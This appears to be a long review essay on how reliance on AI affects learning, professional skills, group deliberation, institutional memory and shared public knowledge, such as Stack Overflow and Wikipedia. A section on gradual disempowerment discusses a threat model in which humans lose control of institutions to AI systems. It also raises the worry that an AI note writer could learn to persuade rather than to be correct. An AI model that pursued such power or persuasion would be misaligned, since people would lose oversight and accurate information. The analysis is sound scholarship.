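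Bastani and colleagues also tested a remedy by giving a third group of students the same model with extra instructions. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*, this tutor used input from teachers and guided students with hints instead of simply giving them answers. Its users did 127% better than the control group on the practice problems, and their exam scores afterward were not lower by a statistically detectable amount.

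That is encouraging because the tutor needed no new model, and anyone who builds a product on an existing one could add similar instructions. But it doesn't show that the tutor taught students anything extra. Students who used it did more than twice as well as the control group in practice, but the exam results show only that they did not clearly do worse.

In other designs, the person does the work and the AI comments on it. In a preregistered trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, also in Fan's review, people practiced empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by almost one standard deviation. But making learners do everything themselves can backfire. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those who were told what to change. Novices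 often did not know how to act on the questions.

Researchers can randomly assign students an interface, but not how they think while using it. A student given hints can click through them until the answer appears, and a student given an ordinary chatbot can work out the answer first and use the chatbot to check it. The trials therefore show that interface design affects learning in some settings. The explanation that learners must do the thinking themselves is plausible but unproven.

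People may also avoid a tutor that makes them work. ChatGPT's Study Mode and the learning modes in Claude Code are meant to build understanding, but a student with a deadline can go back to the ordinary version. Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will help more than "at the margins", because the temptation to ask for the answer remains. In the Turkish trial, by contrast, the researchers decided which version each student had. A school can do the same in class, but it has less control over homework.

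### A month of judging the news

The fraction and reading experiments each took about 15 minutes, but *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks as they tried to tell real news items from AI-generated ones. Each item had a headline and a picture. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

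The chatbot raised accuracy on the items being discussed by about 21 percentage points on average. On the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, while people recognized real ones about as well as before.

The experiment had no control group of people who did the same task for a month without the chatbot, so there is no way to tell whether the chatbot caused the apparent decline in skill. Participants may have become bored with the task, or the later items may have been harder. The week 0 score is not a true starting point either, because participants had already talked to the chatbot when they judged those new items. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a group without AI would help separate these explanations.

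The study's own data also include a better measure of lasting skill, which is how well people judged the first items of each session, before any help that day. This score fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, but the drop was not statistically significant. The larger decline appeared only right after people had used the chatbot, so it may reflect tiredness or a temporary habit of relying on it. A month of correction did not make people measurably better at spotting fakes, and the experiment is not strong evidence that it made them worse. Even so, about a quarter of participants started out skeptical and came to trust the chatbot, and one of them credited it with teaching him to check several sources.

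Rani and colleagues also examined the chatbot's conversational strategies. On fake items, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do slightly worse during the conversation and better on new items afterward, which is consistent with the idea of desirable difficulties. But the team checked 21 strategies against several outcomes, and with so many comparisons a few are likely to look important by chance.

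### Doctors who already had the skill

To show that AI makes people lose a skill, researchers have to study people who already had it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

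The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A comparison of before and after cannot rule out other changes over the same period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and differences in the patients as possible explanations. No group of doctors went without the software throughout, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened anyway. Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", and that it was larger in centers that had started with higher detection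 rates. But chance would also produce this second pattern, because a center that does unusually well in one period will, on average, do less well in the next.

The drop may also matter less than it seems. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), but they are so rare that the researchers could have missed a real difference.

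Even if the software did cause the drop, patients might still be better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points. If that gain comes on top of the doctors' original rate, and unaided examinations lose 6 points, a center finds adenomas in more patients than before if it uses the software in more than about 43% of examinations. But if doctors in those trials had also become worse without the software, the trials would overstate its benefit. In the worst case, the real gain over the original rate would be only 2.1 points, and the center would need to use the software in about 74% of examinations. These figures are rough because they combine results from different doctors and patients, but they suggest that the worst arrangement is to use the software often enough to weaken doctors' attention but not often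 enough to make up for it.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without detection software, then with it, then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

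The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had it. Their rate afterward was 36.3%, but once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, it was practically the same as at the start. The less experienced doctors did better while using the software, but they didn't learn much from it or become measurably worse after it was removed.

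This trial had no parallel control group either, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. It may also be a poor test of the Polish result. Doctors who had stopped noticing very small adenomas would score worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. And the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the software, since it did not help them even when it was on.

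Two other studies of colonoscopy had more encouraging results. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes results from Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with detection software did better in later colonoscopies, although the study compared only six doctors. Deskilling in colonoscopy is a reasonable suspicion, supported by one study but not confirmed by later work.

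Programmers also lost access to AI outside an experiment when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarizes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Less experienced users worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced users became slightly slower at routine tasks. But ChatGPT had been available for only a few months and was much worse at programming than current models, so the result may reflect that early version more than how programmers would cope without AI today.

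### Calculators and satellite navigation

Even if people lose skills, that may not be a problem. Most adults no longer do long division by hand, and many drivers would struggle to cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map, but few people regret this. Calculators and satellite navigation do these jobs better, and they free the time people once spent learning to do them. On this view, testing people without the assistant measures how they would do in a situation that seldom arises.

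The formula for relying on an AI, from the discussion of reasoning problems, shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a user accepts its right and wrong answers as often as participants did in the first of those experiments. If her own accuracy falls by ten percentage points, her accuracy with the AI falls by less than one point, because she rarely uses her own answer. She loses the full ten points only when she works alone. The AI roughly doubles her accuracy, so on average she is far better off with the AI and a weaker skill than with her original skill and no AI.

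But assistants differ from calculators in ways that weaken the comparison. A calculator is almost never wrong about arithmetic, and it works without a connection to the company that made it. Satellite navigation makes more mistakes, but a driver who reaches a river with no bridge can see that the directions were wrong. An assistant's mistakes are often harder to notice, as they were for the people who accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers to short puzzles.

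Assistants also take over a wider range of work than earlier technologies did. Fan argues that those technologies automated simpler mental tasks, and that schools responded by teaching the harder ones that machines could not do. Students now hand over many of those too. Anthropic classified 574,740 student conversations with Claude, 39.8% of them as creating and 30.2% as analyzing. This makes it harder to say what schools should teach instead, but it doesn't show that students are losing these abilities, since people can learn from work they share with an assistant.

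### When a lost skill matters

A skill that people no longer practice still matters if they need it to check the system. The engineers who learned Trio with AI fell furthest behind the others on debugging, which they would need to catch mistakes in AI-written code. But checking often takes less skill than doing the work. A person can tell without long division that three cups of coffee can't cost $300, and a programmer can find many errors by running the code. People may be able to give up much of a skill if they keep enough to recognize a bad result.

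They also need the skill if they sometimes have to work without the system. The Polish doctors did so whenever the software was off, and anyone who uses an online assistant has to during an outage. How much this matters depends on how often the system is unavailable and how long the work can wait. A hospital can manage if enough of its doctors still work well unaided, but that doesn't help a patient whose own doctor does not.

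Finally, people may need one skill to learn another. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can add fractions, but a student who doesn't understand them will have trouble with algebra. Failing to acquire such a skill does more harm than losing it, because an adult who has forgotten how to divide fractions has already used them to learn algebra. The harm is also slow to appear, because a student can hand in good work for years before reaching something the assistant cannot do for her.

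Many of the programmers who now review AI-written code learned to debug before assistants could do it for them. If beginners delegate debugging from the start, they may produce more code in their first years but still be unprepared to take over as reviewers.

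## How groups and institutions coordinate through AI systems

Suppose a hospital department wants to change its night schedule. It needs a shared record of who works when and what people agreed last time. Someone has to summarize what the staff want and draft a new schedule, and then the department or its head has to decide. An AI system can take over any of this work. It can transcribe meetings and store the notes, summarize the staff's emails, draft the schedule, and approve it if the department allows that.

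Mistakes made early carry through to the end. If the summary omits that two nurses can't work Fridays, the draft probably won't account for it either, and the people voting on the draft may never learn of the problem. A final human vote protects the group only if the voters can find out what the summary left out.

### An AI mediator

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) is the main controlled test of AI mediation. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and ran experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. The system is an aggregator, which combines many people's beliefs or writings into one output and returns it to them.

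In a typical session, about five people each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to run a simulated election. The participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used those criticisms to draft revised statements. Participants preferred the best revised statement to the best original one about two-thirds of the time.

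The researchers compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to write statements for the others. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who earned a bonus for winning but had no professional experience. The machine also wrote longer statements (126 words on average, against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

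Groups also agreed more after using the machine. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about 8 percentage points. In a group of five, one person switching sides changes the gap by 40 points, so the average effect is roughly one person switching sides in every five discussions. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. It seemed to rise when groups preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, which suggests that mediation matters more than whether a machine does it.

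In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of the members. The machine gave their opinions a weight of about 0.29 in its first statements, in line with their share of the group, and about 0.36 in its revised ones. Even so, people moved toward the majority's position more often than away from it.

The results held up in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. On some questions, separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. One concern is that the AI was steering them. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of its statements and the direction people moved, but their estimate was positive (p = 0.15), so they can't rule out a small effect. The system also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group could use it to agree on something false.

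Later work has focused more on the purpose of such systems than on testing them. Tessler's follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), broadens the goal from consensus to a clear account of what a group agrees and disagrees on, which the group can then vote on or negotiate. This partly answers Volpe's objection, summarized in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), that a system built to maximize consensus may work against deliberation. But the follow-up describes relatively little empirical work on how well language models do these tasks.

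*Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because even when a mediator can process thousands of opinions, each participant still has to read, write and come back. This saves time, but it also removes the stage at which participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could read a statement and object that it misrepresented them.

### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes, a program on the social network X, lets volunteers add context to misleading posts. They propose notes and rate one another's, and a note appears to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In September 2025, X began allowing AI systems to propose notes, which are labeled as AI-written, but people still do all the rating.

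The largest of these systems, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that raters found helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). It used only 22% of the ratings, partly because it deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after just three ratings. Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between the launch of AI writing and September 2026.

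Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe the AI notes as an addition to human ones. Their figures mostly support this. If the Community Writer's June share still held in September, all other writers together were producing about 11% fewer helpful notes than human writers had produced before the launch, so most of the AI's output was additional. But on 42% of the posts with a helpful note, no human had proposed a note. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. If so, some, but not all, of those posts would have received a human note without the AI. Nobody knows how many volunteers would resume writing if the AI stopped.

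AI notes also received higher ratings than human ones in an outside test. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes, using more than 108,000 ratings. (Bakker also worked on the Habermas Machine.) On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

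Yet X publicly showed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. Their system could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When they counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

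All of these results measure raters' approval. A note that pleases people of opposing views is probably more accurate than one that pleases a single side, but raters can approve a note without opening the source it cites. An earlier study cited by Miller and colleagues found 97% of a set of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but human volunteers wrote those notes. The Community Writer relies partly on a model trained on what raters liked in the past, which could teach it to be persuasive as well as correct.

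X has also tried a process closer to the Habermas Machine's. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes "collaborative notes", in which an experienced volunteer flags a post, an AI drafts a note, and the AI then revises the note using people's ratings and suggestions.

### Sorting what the public said

When governments ask the public to comment on proposed rules, officials have to read the responses. The UK government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help. In its first live trial, on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, Consult identified themes in more than 2,000 responses to six questions. Computer Weekly reports that officials checked and refined the themes before the tool sorted each response into them. According to TechInformed, people also reviewed every response by hand because this was a trial.

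The tool's makers evaluated it themselves in *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) and judged it generally good at matching responses to themes. Digital Government Hub's summary page, also titled *Consult Evaluation*, reports an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1, which combines how many of the correct themes the tool found with how many of its choices were correct. The errors made almost no difference to which themes ranked as most common. That is reassuring if officials want to know what most people think, but a ranking can stay accurate despite many errors that would hide an unusual and important objection.

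Consult sorted tens of thousands of responses to a later consultation in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the tool had two chances to match a group. If agreement means choosing identical themes, the tool's agreement rate, averaged across the two groups, must have been between 60% and 69%, which is still slightly higher than the rate between the groups.

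The savings are less certain. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggests in *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that Consult could save officials 75,000 days of analysis a year, which cost £20 million in staff time. That appears to be the whole cost of analyzing about 500 consultations, and officials would still spend some of it on checking the tool's output. In the larger consultation, the team also read stakeholders' responses in full, so the analysis of other respondents' views depended more heavily on the tool.

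### When the summary becomes the record

An organization's staff hold much of its memory and know which colleague to ask about what, an arrangement called transactive memory that also occurs in couples. Suppose a hospital department starts using an assistant to summarize its meetings. At first someone still takes minutes, but after a few months the minutes seem redundant. People stop writing down the reasons for decisions because anyone can ask the assistant, and the summary becomes the record. Only people who attended a meeting can notice when its summary gives the wrong reason for a decision, so nobody will catch the error after they leave.

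This sequence is conjecture, though parts of it are plausible. In the experiments by Risko and colleagues, people often failed to notice changes to information they had saved themselves, and a new employee reading someone else's meeting summary has even less to compare it with. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that an institution loses some of its capacity for judgment each time it bypasses people, until they still have their votes and formal authority but lack the expertise to contest a decision. The argument concerns a future with much more capable AI and doesn't show that this has happened in any existing organization.

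AI could also improve an organization's memory. Staff take knowledge with them when they leave, and an assistant that can search ten years of emails might recover the forgotten reason for a decision. Much depends on whether the organization keeps the original material. Officials using Consult work from themes that an AI helped to write, but they can check those themes against the original responses. A department that deletes its meeting recordings and keeps only the summaries loses that option, though it could at least ask people who attended to check a sample of summaries while they still remember what happened.

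### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar worry to whole societies. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people to operate. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate its workers. It also needs soldiers, who can refuse orders, and officials, who use their own judgment when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, which are a more visible way of controlling a government.

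If AI systems did most of the work, a government could collect its revenue from them and would need less cooperation from the public. Elections might continue, but politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. People could lose influence without any AI disobeying anyone, because companies and states that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. Action by one part of society might not make up for people's loss of influence in another. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living when it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

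The rentier state is the best historical evidence offered for the claim that a state's dependence on its citizens matters. Such a state lives on income such as oil revenue, so it can be less responsive to its citizens. This doesn't show that democracy fails without that dependence. Norway is only a partial counterexample. It has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, but it was already one before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens.

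One objection is that people would keep their political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, expects humans to go on voting, electing representatives and regulating AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that voting might continue, but doubt that it would still control much. They need to explain why voters would not elect someone who promised to reverse that loss of control.

Ownership gives people another source of power. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter argued that shareholders would still receive most of the profits of AI-run companies, much as they now profit from companies they don't understand. On this view, AI is more likely to concentrate power in a few people than to take it from everyone. This is a serious objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to people who own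 no shares. Other commenters suggested that people could ask trustworthy AI advisers where events were heading and how to change course. One of them also worried that an assistant built to satisfy people's preferences would respect their wish not to think about where events were heading.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' argument counts only the feedback that makes matters worse. People organize, strike and vote against changes they dislike, and their fear of AI could provoke a major conflict well before the technology displaced them. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, but they answer mainly by describing pressures that work against this. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, though it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

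People may also be able to take back what they have delegated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone doesn't meet that definition, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or replace whoever makes them. But even if switching cost nothing, an institution could use that power only if someone noticed that the system was failing and someone could do the work another way. The Scottish Government could have dropped Consult after its trial, because people had reviewed every response by hand. It might find this much harder if its officials had read only the themes for ten years.

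## How private reliance can shrink public knowledge

A whole profession, like a single organization, can lose knowledge if its members stop adding to the records they all use.

Suppose a programmer's payment system fails about once a week for no obvious reason. After two days she finds the cause, a rare conflict between two pieces of software, and fixes it. She could describe the problem and fix on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. That would take her another hour and might save dozens of strangers two days each, but she would get almost none of the benefit.

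Economists call this an externality, an effect on people other than the one who makes the decision. Programmers who consider only their own work will publish fewer answers than would be best for programmers as a whole. Stack Overflow partly solved this problem because asking in public was often the quickest way to get help, and the answers stayed online for everyone else. If an AI assistant finds the conflict in ten minutes, the programmer doesn't need to ask publicly. She is better off, but the exchange stays in a private chat.

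### Effort that produces two kinds of knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what could happen when a whole community relies on AI in this way. It distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. The programmer needs general knowledge of how the two pieces of software work and context-specific knowledge of how she has set up her own system.

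The two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning each is worth more when a person has the other. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific knowledge is worth nothing by itself. For example, a doctor who observes all of a patient's symptoms may still be unable to treat him without knowing how the disease works.

When people make an effort to learn, they gain both kinds of knowledge. The programmer who spends two days on her bug learns about her own system and also learns facts about the software that could help others. In the model, part of this general knowledge reaches the community automatically, but each person's contribution is too small to affect her own decisions, so she decides how hard to work based only on what she will learn about her own situation.

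In the basic model, the AI gives only context-specific advice. People put less effort into learning what the AI already provides. A larger stock of general knowledge increases their effort, because it makes knowing their own situation more useful.

### The equations

The model represents both kinds of knowledge as estimates of an unknown number. An estimate's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so higher precision means smaller errors. *G*(*x*) is the chance that an estimate with precision *x* lands within one unit of the truth, and *g*(*x*) is how fast that chance rises as *x* increases.

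The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is the precision of the community's shared estimate. A person's context-specific precision, *Y*, is what she starts with, plus λ*e* from her own effort *e*, plus the precision of the AI's advice. General knowledge alone is worth Δ*G*, and getting both estimates right adds Δ*X*. Effort costs *e*^α/α, where a larger α means that the cost rises more steeply. She works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her:

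Δ*X* · *G*(*X*) · λ · *g*(*Y*) = *e*^(α − 1).

The left side is the gain. It grows with *X*, because context-specific knowledge is useful only when the general estimate is also right. The gain shrinks as the AI becomes more precise, because *g* falls as *Y* rises.

Everyone's effort then feeds the stock that the next group of people inherits:

*X*(*t*+1) = [*S* + 1/(*X*(*t*) + *L* · *e*(*t*))]^(−1).

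*L* measures how well the community pools what its members learn, so *L* · *e* is the new general knowledge added in one period. *S* is how fast knowledge goes out of date, for example when software changes or new diseases appear. Even perfect knowledge today would leave a stock of only 1/*S* tomorrow, so people have to keep learning to maintain the stock.

Whether the stock can fall to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort as the reward for it shrinks. When *X* is tiny, aging removes about *S* · *X*² of the stock each period, so the effort needed to replace the loss is proportional to *X*². At that size, the chance *G*(*X*) is roughly proportional to the square root of *X*, so the effort condition makes people's actual effort proportional to *X* raised to the power 1/[2(α − 1)].

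That power equals 2 when α − 1 = 1/4. If α − 1 is below 1/4, effort shrinks faster than the loss it has to replace, so a very small stock runs down to zero. Above 1/4, such a stock grows again. At the threshold, a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by 4%.

Above the threshold, the community always settles at one positive level of knowledge, which a more precise AI lowers. Below it, knowledge may settle at a high level or fall to zero, depending on how much the community starts with. A more precise AI raises the starting amount needed to avoid falling to zero, and past a certain precision, knowledge falls to zero from any starting amount. Acemoglu and colleagues call this outcome knowledge collapse. Even perfectly good personal advice is then useless, because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it.

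### A worked example

The following example applies the equations to invented values, so its results are not findings from the paper. Let Δ*G* = 0 and Δ*X* = 1, so that a decision succeeds only when both estimates are right. The example also uses α = 1.2, λ = 4, *L* = 10, *S* = 0.5 and a starting context-specific precision of 0.25.

Without AI, the stock of public knowledge settles near 1.21 and decisions succeed 49.5% of the time. When people get an AI with a precision of 2, they cut their effort by more than 99%, from 0.185 to 0.001. Success still rises to 63% in the first period because the AI's advice is good and the stock is still intact. The stock then falls to 0.76, 0.55 and 0.43, and success falls to 53%, 47% and 42%. In this example, the stock keeps falling toward zero.

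By the third period people make worse decisions than they did without AI, but they save nearly all their effort. If saved effort counts as a benefit, as it does in the model, they remain better off until the sixth period. In each generation, a person also does better by using the AI than by giving it up alone, since no one person can restore the stock of public knowledge.

A less precise AI leaves people better off in the long run. At a precision of 0.5, the stock of public knowledge settles at about 0.92, and decisions succeed 46% of the time, slightly less often than without AI. But after subtracting effort, people get 0.42 per period with this AI and 0.39 without it. At a precision of 1, the stock again falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, long-run welfare peaks at a limited level of AI precision and falls beyond it.

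These results depend heavily on α. The table gives long-run success rates for three values of α, with an AI precision of 2 and everything else unchanged. The second column shows how much a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort.

| α | Fall in effort | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5% | 49.5% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 3.3% | 52.6% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 63.0% | 65.4% |

At α = 1.3, the threshold rules out a complete collapse, but the community ends up with less than 2% of its former stock of knowledge. At α = 2, people keep learning even when the AI is good, and the same AI permanently improves their decisions while saving them effort. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward for learning, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate because their paper is purely theoretical.

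### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow looks like the clearest real case of the process in the model. Its users asked about 207,000 questions in March 2014, its busiest month. According to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), they asked 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and only 969 in September 2026. Published counts differ somewhat, but by any of them the site has lost nearly all its new questions. For December 2025, Cornelißen gives 4,166, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862, and PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 3,314.

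AI cannot explain the whole decline, which began years before ChatGPT. New users had long complained of hostile moderators, and in one sample of 968 posts from newcomers, 49% met obstacles such as closure or a lack of replies. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's rules on AI content make the later figures harder to interpret. But PPC Land points out that the site received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022 despite the complaints.

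The best evidence on AI's own effect comes from *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), which used four other sites for comparison, chosen because ChatGPT should have had less effect on them. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users could not officially access ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics sites, and ChatGPT was still poor at advanced mathematics. The comparison would remove the effect of anything unrelated to ChatGPT that reduced posting on all such sites.

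Weekly posts on Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, then to about 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the other sites, the drop averaged 15% over those six months and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. The estimate for questions alone was 10% and statistically weaker.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT sped up the decline in its first six months. The estimated effect is probably too low, since some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway. But no similar comparison can show how much of the far larger fall since then is due to AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues decided not to extend theirs because language models had become better at mathematics and available in Russia and China, so the four sites no longer served as a comparison.

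Posting fell among experienced users as well as beginners. Relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time users, 22% among people who had posted between 1 and 100 times, and 15% among those with more than 100 earlier posts. Among users with more than ten posts, answers fell more than questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer people were there to see the answers. If so, the shrinking audience caused some of the later decline, even where AI couldn't answer the question.

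The remaining questions are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI system to classify a sample of questions about Python programming. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about a third of the total to under 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in popular topics, on which language models had plenty of training data.

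Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes. This holds for the share of questions that are advanced but not for their number, which would have fallen from about 16,000 a month to about 2,000 if the shares for Python applied to the whole site. Losing basic questions may do little harm, since the site had already answered many of them. Losing most of the advanced ones is more worrying, because they are more likely to concern problems that nobody has yet solved in public.

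According to *Beyond Code* (2025), a 2024 study by Burtch and colleagues found that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site where programmers also share knowledge. The drop on Stack Overflow therefore did not happen simply because people lost interest in talking online.

*Coding Alone?* (Jiang, 2026) studied public discussion on GitHub by following about 38,000 freelance developers from 2019 to 2025. Before mid-2022, when a developer produced more code, they also tended to review and comment more on other people's work. Afterward this link was about 44% weaker. In a smaller group of 237 developers, the change matched the dates when they said they had adopted AI. The link would also weaken if AI helped developers write more code while they discussed other people's work as much as before, so the finding doesn't show that they contributed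 less.

### Reading and contributing

A community can lose contributors while people keep reading what it has already written. Counts of new questions on Stack Overflow don't measure how many people read its roughly 24 million old questions and 36 million answers. In October 2026, the company's vice president for community similarly argued that predictions of the site's death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026).

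This is a fair reply to the claim that the old answers have gone, but it is less reassuring about the future, because answers about software go out of date as the software changes. In the model, a stock that nobody adds to still loses value at the rate *S*.

Wikipedia shows the reverse pattern, because the evidence that people are reading it less is clearer than the evidence that they are writing less for it. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. The Foundation attributed the trend to generative AI and AI search summaries, according to Pew Research Center. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* reports that the decline appeared only after the Foundation reclassified traffic from March to August 2025, having found that some apparently human visits came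 from bots designed to avoid detection. If the 2024 figures still include some disguised bots, the real fall in human reading is smaller.

Bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, and some of those bots presumably supplied AI systems that passed the content on to people. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary of an article benefits from the article but doesn't see the "edit" button or the request for donations. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. The forecast is plausible, but the evidence that editing has already fallen is weak.

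In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia. They took 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020 and had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, write an encyclopedia entry for each title. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, people should have turned away most from the articles it could imitate well.

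In the year after ChatGPT's launch, views of Wikipedia articles that it imitated well fell relative to views of articles that it imitated badly. Edits to newer articles showed a similar relative decline, but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard, and for older articles the difference was close to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues cite these results as evidence that people both read and wrote less. The evidence for less writing is only suggestive, and an earlier study of Wikipedia as a whole found no significant drop in activity.

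Even the result for views may not be due to ChatGPT. Activity hardly changed on the articles that GPT-3.5 imitated well, and the gap appeared mainly because activity rose on the others. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so many of the articles it imitated badly may have covered later events, and news could have drawn readers and editors to them.

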